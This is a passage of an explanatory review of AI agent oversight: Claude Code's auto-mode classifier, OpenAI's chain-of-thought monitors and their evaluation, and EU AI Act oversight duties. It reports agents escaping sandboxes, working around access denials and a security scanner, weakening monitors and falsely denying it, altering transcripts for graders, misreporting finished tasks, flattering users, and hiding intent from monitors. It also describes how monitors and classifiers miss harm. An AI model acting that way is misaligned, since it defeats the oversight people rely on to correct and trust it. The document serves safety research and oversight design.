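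*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this arrangement with people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group, an AI model allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% among people who had to decide on all 18 actions themselves.

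Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a user is entitled to accept something they didn't ask for. For example, 84% of participants in the group with the model let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants also saw only a neutral description of each action. They weren't told that the model had flagged it as a possible overreach, or why. A warning with a reason might have worked better.

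A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, much as Baum and colleagues propose for agents that handle correspondence. Participants in this group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

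Auto mode mostly avoids this problem because the classifier's denial stands unless the user steps in. After a denial, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and the user gets a prompt only after repeated denials. But by then the agent has tried several things the classifier flagged as dangerous, and approving the prompt switches auto mode back on. Anthropic's study did not test how well people handle these prompts.

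### Problems with Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The study used clearly dangerous commands, which suits a classifier that comes with a long list of actions to block. In real work, whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user meant.

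The 52 real overreaching actions are a better test of that. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Some of the 52 actions are known only because an employee refused them, so people do stop some overreach in their own work.

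The testers were not working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt, and may know that a database with an ordinary name holds the company's live data. Real users might therefore catch many more dangerous commands than the testers did, but even three times as many would be about 41%, less than half of the classifier's 89%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

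This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because the sessions were not randomly assigned. People had to opt in to auto mode at that time, and those who did may have been more experienced or used it for safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless auto mode sessions than harmless manual ones, auto mode would look better than it was. Another AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic does not report how often a person would have agreed with it.

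Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent in something it reads. It made 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of these attacks even without auto mode. When Trajectory Labs turned off the permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts against those models succeeded, or about one in 1,100.

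Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement came on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Tests by outside researchers

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

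*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, which focused on requests where the user's goal was clear but it was unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 such scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many got through because the agent edited project files, and the classifier doesn't check most of those edits. Anthropic exempts them because developers can review and undo them later, but later review helps little if the edited file takes effect immediately. The test covered the spring 2026 version, and Anthropic has changed the rules many times since.

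*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. In the first set, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. In the second, where a harmless-looking command ran a program that secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so these figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

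The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects. An AI model then checks a short report of those effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes the changes and sends the agent the reason. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second.

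They also varied what the checking model could read. Each dangerous task in the second set had a harmless version with the same request and command, which let them count false alarms.

| What the checking model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
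| The full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without evidence of what the command did, more dialogue made the model more likely to flag both dangerous and harmless tasks. Predictions of the command's effects prevented more harm but did not reduce false alarms. The model could distinguish dangerous commands from their harmless counterparts only when it had the observed effects.

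The model did best when it was given only the command and its effects. Adding the dialogue raised the number of tasks that ended in harm from about one of the 102 to eight. The increase may be partly chance, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that extra text can make a checker worse.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested their own system on the kind of hidden harm they built it to find. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the researchers cut off its network access. Still, their results suggest that a checker needs evidence about a command's effects more than it needs the agent's explanation. Anthropic has added some such evidence. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

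### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a plan for the task before it changes any code. The user can approve the plan, edit it, or send it back and say what to change.

The 39% figure doesn't show how often users catch faulty plans, because nobody has counted how many of the plans were faulty. Users often reject a plan as part of working out what to do, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work in progress. There are also far fewer plans than commands to read. Still, the figure suggests that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

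A plan is easier for the user to check than a command. Users know what they want, so they can quickly see from a plan whether the agent has misunderstood. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. To judge a command, the user has to work out what it will do to the computer. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

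Developers also seem to use diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes. Those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, but a diff gives them something concrete to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that plans and diffs give people the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, gives them very little.

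An agent can follow a good, approved plan and still carry out one of its steps in a destructive way. The plan is also only the agent's account of what it intends to do.

Plan review could, however, help with the classifier's main weakness, judging what the user has consented to. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up old branches (separate versions of the code). If the plan lists three branches that the agent will delete from the shared server, the user can object to one or explicitly authorise all three. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a specific instruction can override most of the classifier's blocks, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" cannot. With plan review, the user would decide what the agent may do, and the classifier would check whether each command stayed within those limits. None of these studies tested plan review and a classifier together.

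### Who answers for a missed command

A user who manually approves a coding agent's commands has the power to stop them, but Sterz and colleagues also require knowledge and self-control. The user may have neither when a prompt hides a command's effects and follows fifty prompts for harmless commands. Because the user clicked "approve", they can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure in which the company that designed the prompt had a large part.

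In auto mode, the user may never see the command. Responsibility then shifts towards Anthropic, which chose the model, wrote the default rules, made auto mode the default, and knows roughly how often it fails. An organisation's administrators share some responsibility because they can forbid particular actions outright or tell the classifier which systems to trust. Users decide what work to give the agent and can add their own rules.

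This division can leave gaps. An administrator may write a rule that tells the classifier to block something, without realising that a developer can add an exception. A user may tell Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, but the classifier can lose that instruction if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic's documentation explains both problems and recommends firmer rules that avoid them, but someone still has to know that those rules are necessary. It may also be hard to find out afterwards what went wrong, as only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

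Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety and recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if they review a few important changes carefully, with the plan and the likely effects in front of them. Users can set a rule that always prompts them before such a change, even in auto mode. But if they see only another one-line command, they are relying on the kind of check that caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and they will probably be blamed when it fails.

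## A monitor that reads the reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode keeps the agent's explanations away from the classifier that checks its commands. OpenAI, by contrast, monitors the coding agents its own employees use with a second AI model that reads everything the agent wrote, including its chain of thought. The model sends suspicious sessions to staff, who act on them.

The monitor is an example of AI control, a group of proposals for supervising a model that might be untrustworthy. Developers try to train models to behave well, but they can't yet confirm that the training worked. Control adds safeguards that should limit the damage if it didn't. No company has enough people to review everything its agents do, so other models do most of the reviewing and people look only at the cases those models flag.

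### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of sessions

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor as it was in March 2026. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It received the whole conversation, the agent's chain of thought, its commands and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it categorised any suspicious behaviour, rated its severity and alerted staff. People saw only the sessions it flagged, which also gave employees some privacy.

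In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced a moderate alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, meaning the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal.

Tens of millions of sessions means at least 20 million, so at most one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. Staff had about seven of these alerts a day, few enough to read carefully.

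In one flagged session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a method that followed the rules. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

### Why employee reports are a weak yardstick

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This doesn't establish the monitor's overall hit rate, because employees can report only what they notice. They are likely to notice a deleted file or an agent that openly ignores an instruction, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to detect too. If agents misbehaved in 500 sessions and employees noticed 20, a monitor could catch all 20 and still miss most of the other 480. Appeals against social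 media platforms' decisions are a poor measure of error for the same reason.

A small number of reports adds to the uncertainty. Suppose employees had reported 30 sessions, and these were a random sample of all the misbehaviour. A monitor that flagged all 30 could still miss nearly 10% of misbehaviour overall.

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. In an OpenAI test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the monitor got a perfect score, but the company noted that the test was easier than real work in several respects.

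If a company uses its strongest model as the monitor and that model is untrustworthy, its reports about similar models may be untrustworthy too. An older model is less likely to share a new model's faults, but it may not be able to follow the new model's work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that more capable models generally made better monitors, so a developer who chooses an older model for its independence gives up some monitoring skill. Running both kinds of monitor on the same sessions would reduce the problem but cost more.

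### From reviewing sessions to interrupting them

A review after the session can't undo what the agent has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent looking for faster ways to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. Contributors to the public project it was working on were supposed to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the agent did that instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

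The agent in that case could work on its own for very long periods. A monitor that runs only after a session ends may start reading days after the damage is done.

During 2026, OpenAI added several ways to step in earlier:

| System | What it checks | When | What can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor (March) | The finished session | Within 30 minutes of its end | Nothing during the session |
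| Auto-review (April) | Each request to act outside the sandbox | Before the action | The reviewing agent's denial |
| Long-session monitor (July) | The session so far | While the agent works | An automatic pause, which the user can lift |
| Expanded monitoring (August) | Model training, tests and some other work with tools | While the model works | Staff, after an urgent alert |

Auto-review is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied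 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check. They recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well.

The long-session monitor looks for harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI describes an agent that got around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. The agent wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity.

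### The agents that nobody was monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, in which OpenAI concludes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. That monitoring wasn't running on those agents. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI was judging a later system against an incident it already knew about.

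The 99.9% coverage applied to internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The monitor could not catch problems in sessions it did not receive, however well it interpreted agents' reasoning.

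OpenAI then widened the coverage. Classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or part of a word), and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

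Under this rule, continuing has to be justified, whereas Penda's clinicians could acknowledge a red alert and carry on. But a fast agent could still have up to an hour to do harm. Someone also has to carry out the pause, and if three teams get the same page, each may expect another to act. An automatic pause, like the one in the long-session monitor, would avoid this problem.

The newest description, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), lists four automated layers that come before humans respond. It also covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic. These tests and audits measure detection much better than employee reports do, because investigators can count misses that no employee noticed.

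The monitor also needs protection. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside review that found new weaknesses in the system as it stood on July 21. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which coding agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. Neither run stopped automatically, according to *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026).

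Responsibility is clearer here than in most of the earlier cases. OpenAI builds the agents, decides which of them to monitor and employs the people who can stop them. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, OpenAI had the power to prevent the July breach and could have had the knowledge needed to do so. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning and no way to shut them down.

### Testing what a monitor can learn from reasoning

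To find out how much the chain of thought helps, researchers need cases where they know what the model did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built a set of such tests at OpenAI. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent, because a monitor that doesn't understand French can't learn anything from reasoning in French, even if that reasoning is honest.

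They use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. For example, the researchers add a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few known solutions. One physics problem about the speed of a particle has three, each using different results from relativity. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor should find it in the reasoning.
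- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks in which the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, the model must have cheated.

Their score, called g-mean², combines the two numbers needed to judge any check:

**score = hit rate × (1 − false alarm rate)**

Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 sessions. The table compares four monitors:

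| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Score | Share of sessions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 16 cheating sessions and 4 honest ones | 80% | 5% | 0.76 | 92% |
| Flags every session | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20% |
| Flags no sessions | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

The monitor that flags nothing is right about 80% of sessions, but it is useless because it catches no cheating, so it gets a low score. The score also stays the same if cheating becomes rarer while the two rates stay fixed, so researchers can use it to compare models even if some cheat more often than others.

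For the same reason, the score is a poor measure of how much work a monitor creates for staff. If 1,000 of 20 million sessions contained serious misbehaviour, a monitor with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% would score 0.98. It would catch 990 of the bad sessions but also flag about 200,000 good ones. OpenAI's monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts, so its false alarm rate at that level cannot have been higher than 0.005%. A rate that low usually requires a strict threshold, which misses more real cases.

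Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen D without the professor's note. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the note and 85% of the time with it. The note then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. Nobody can tell which answers those are, so a monitor gets the full hit-rate score if it detects the note's influence in at least 71% of the D answers. If it detects the influence in only half of the D answers, it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.7. The researchers also measure false alarms separately with and without the note, so that a monitor can't score well by handling only the easier case.

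### Reasoning compared with actions alone

Guan and colleagues gave monitors different parts of the agent's record. Monitors that saw only its actions and final answers got middling scores, and those that saw only its chain of thought did significantly better. Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. More written steps give a monitor more chances to find a sign of trouble, the second factor in the chain that determines how many errors get caught. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model needs more computing time and may be slightly less capable. Guan and colleagues call these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

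Letting a weaker monitor think for longer also raised its score faster when it could see the agent's chain of thought. This matters for AI control, which may have to rely on a weaker but more trusted model to supervise a stronger one.

Some misbehaviour barely shows in the reasoning. In one group of tests, the agent's tools failed and some models falsely reported that they had finished the task. A lie like that takes no planning, and monitors missed real cases of it. In the other outcome-property tests, almost every miss the researchers examined seemed to come from a mistake in the official answer. Reading the reasoning is therefore most useful when the misbehaviour is so complicated that the model has to work it out in writing. Many of the most dangerous actions are probably that complicated, but deleting the wrong database may not be.

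All the monitors were OpenAI models. They may have monitored other OpenAI models unusually well, so comparisons with rival companies' models are less reliable than comparisons between reasoning and actions.

### Problems with the tests

OpenAI released most of the tests in April 2026, and other developers have begun to use them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses them to compare a new model with one of its competitors.

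In August 2026, researchers outside OpenAI who ran the released tests published a critique, which found that some of the "impossible" programming tasks were possible. The tests set a limit on program length by shrinking a reference solution, on the assumption that nobody could write a program that short. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but a model wrote a valid solution in 93 characters. The test counts that solution as cheating, so a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong loses marks.

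Very strict limits made it debatable whether a model had cheated. When a task allowed only 20 characters, a model concluded that the limit must be a typing error and changed it. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score changed by about 17 percentage points depending on which cases the critics counted.

The critique also points out that only the outcome-property tests are about catching harm. A model that reports using a professor's hint may not be as open about sabotage. But outcome-property tests give no result when a model behaves well. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) could not use the one public dataset for such tests because the model under study never misbehaved on it.

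In intervention tests, researchers have to discard the many questions on which the hint had no clear effect. On one set of mathematics problems, the critics could use only 3% to 5%. The remaining questions differ from model to model, which makes the models' scores hard to compare.

Random variation can also look like an effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects one of the team's own results, in which a model had seemed to become harder to monitor late in training. Many of the cases they had counted as deliberate underperformance were ordinary wrong answers. They now use some of a model's answers to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score.

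These problems make a single score an unreliable guarantee of safety. They cast less doubt on the finding that reasoning helps, since the same flawed tests applied to both kinds of monitor.

### Useful reasoning that isn't fully faithful

A chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful to a monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the rest. They add that complete faithfulness is difficult or impossible to measure, but researchers can test whether a monitor makes correct predictions.

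This position is reasonable as long as the missing steps are harmless, but a model may leave out the consideration that mattered most. OpenAI found very low monitorability in tests of whether models favour the user's side in a personal dispute. The models changed their judgments to suit the user, but the monitor often couldn't find the reason in what they wrote.

A model could also deliberately keep something out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at this. In one task, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder reports that success rates on such instructions ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models.

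Low control is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that a monitor will find the relevant information. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the task. A model can also leave something out because it didn't need to write it down.

The outlook has worsened since then. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, finds that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that some kinds of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

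### When training grades the reasoning

Developers can make this worse by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries not to show the grader the chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good.

OpenAI disclosed that this separation had failed in part of the training of several models, when graders saw the chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model that served as the monitor in March. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

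Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, and then does so. A grader that sees only the finished work may miss the deception and give a high score, while one that also sees the reasoning gives a low score. The model can then improve its score by no longer faking results or just by not writing that it does. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and leaving out a sentence may be easier than solving a hard task honestly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

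OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had little effect, because access to the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused.

The remaining concern is that the accident may have suppressed rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score each time. The model could learn to leave out that subject while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind.

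An experiment by Guan and colleagues supports this worry about average scores. When they trained one model to make its reasoning uninformative, its monitorability fell sharply, and some of its reasoning turned into filler such as the word "Weasel". They penalised another model only for mentioning three subjects, and its monitorability score fell slightly on just one of the 13 evaluations. The evaluations can detect general damage to a model's reasoning but could easily miss a narrow omission.

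A developer that acts on its monitor's alerts may create a weaker form of the same pressure. If OpenAI changed its models until the alerts stopped, it might get models that behave better or models that write less about behaving badly. Keeping some tests out of the training process would help OpenAI tell which had happened.

### Private reasoning and justifications

Auto mode's classifier works without reading the agent's messages, while OpenAI's monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. The two approaches are compatible because the agent writes its messages and its reasoning for different readers.

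An agent writes its messages for a user or reviewer, and training rewards messages that make the work look good. It writes its reasoning to help reach an answer, and graders don't normally score it. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes.

In one OpenAI experiment, researchers asked a model a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after it had finished a task. The model reasoned about the question and then replied. Monitors improved more when they could read this new reasoning than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their reasoning. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and describe the results as preliminary.

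Other incidents support this. Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which their monitors were fooled by text in an agent's final response that the agent had probably written to impress a grader. In one of the October incidents, the agent falsely denied removing a monitor.

The checkers also have different jobs. Auto mode has to decide immediately whether a command may run, so a persuasive excuse can lead directly to harm. OpenAI's original monitor looked for reasons to start an investigation. An agent's written plan to get around a restriction is a good reason to raise an alarm, but its assurance that a deletion is safe is a much weaker reason to allow the deletion.

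A sensible rule would be to let the monitor flag an action because of the agent's reasoning, but clear one based only on the command, its observed effects and what the user had authorised. This would cause some false alarms, since a model may consider a bad idea and reject it, so the monitor would need to check what the agent did next. None of these studies tested the rule.

The rule would also need revising if models began to write their reasoning for the monitor. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. Henry reports that they altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR, an AI safety research organisation, evaluated, though only on a small scale. Once an agent writes its reasoning to satisfy a checker, that reasoning is no more trustworthy than its messages. Developers can look for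 this change by planting misbehaviour in tests of each new model and comparing monitors that see the reasoning with monitors that don't.

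## The human overseer required by the EU AI Act

OpenAI chose to have staff follow up its monitor's alerts, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that scores people's creditworthiness or filters job applications. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system, and on the deployer, which uses it. The deployer must assign people to oversee the system, and a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation afterwards.

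### One loan application under four articles

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system gives an applicant a low score because a database still lists a debt that she repaid two years ago.

Article 13 requires the software company to give the bank instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and that help the bank interpret the outputs. These instructions are about the system in general. The bank might learn from them that debt records are sometimes out of date, but not that this applicant's record is.

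Article 14 requires the software company to design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The same person is meant to receive the explanation and act on it. But the company doesn't control how many applications that person has to review in a day, and that workload may affect overreliance as much as the design does.

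Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank does this badly, the person who receives the explanation may not be the one who can act on it. A loan officer may see that the old debt lowered the score but need a manager's permission to depart from the score, while the manager sees only monthly totals. The choice of overseer matters because human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases, as HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending.

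Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She would recognise the mistake at once, but she can't correct the score herself. Unlike the Digital Services Act, Article 86 doesn't provide a complaints procedure or an outside dispute body.

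| Article | Who has the duty | Who gets the information | Can that recipient change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Software company | The bank | Yes, but the information isn't about this applicant |
| 14 | Software company | The overseer | Yes, if the design works as intended |
| 26 | Bank | The overseer | Only if the bank gives them real authority |
| 86 | Bank | The applicant | No |

A job applicant would be in the same position, with an employer in place of the bank. None of the four articles specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch.

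### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for lenders and employers were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Those sections contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, so the bank doesn't yet have to appoint an overseer under the Act.

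That postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the applicant may already be able to use it. But the postponed sections also contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so the bank could argue that its software isn't legally high-risk yet.

EU data protection law gives her some rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, including the rights to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness, cites the 2023 Schufa ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding these rules by having an employee approve decisions that simply follow the score.

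### Professionals who saw a discriminatory reason

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human decision-makers prevent discrimination by an AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. A conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in detail.

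The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

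Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 477 of them a generic model, 474 a fair one and 460 no AI. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose added up more sums or repaid more of the loan.

Those with an AI saw a clear explanation for each applicant. Plus and minus signs showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the overall grade. With the generic model, for example, a man might have two pluses beside his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers also told these professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and left them free to choose either applicant, whatever the grades.

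The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias over nationality remained. With the generic model, their choices discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals often went against the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. But a weak influence that always favours the same group can still change the overall result, and a bank that looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the AI would miss this.

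Pay may explain why the warning had so little effect. In the researchers' tests, the generic models predicted which applicants would do well with about 91% accuracy, and the fair ones with about 85%, so a professional who cared only about earnings had no reason to treat the discriminatory advice as an error. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set, they met those of power and information, but did not necessarily intend to prevent discrimination.

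The experiment only partly tests Article 26. Nobody trained the participants as overseers or gave them the job of preventing discrimination, and the average payment was only about €4 to €6. The results are also average shifts across a group, so they can't be used to calculate how often participants caught individual discriminatory recommendations. A trained overseer who was responsible for fairness might do better. The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

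Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the outcomes of decisions made with AI. They also recommend reviewing overrides, because human overseers sometimes rejected fair advice to suit their own preferences.

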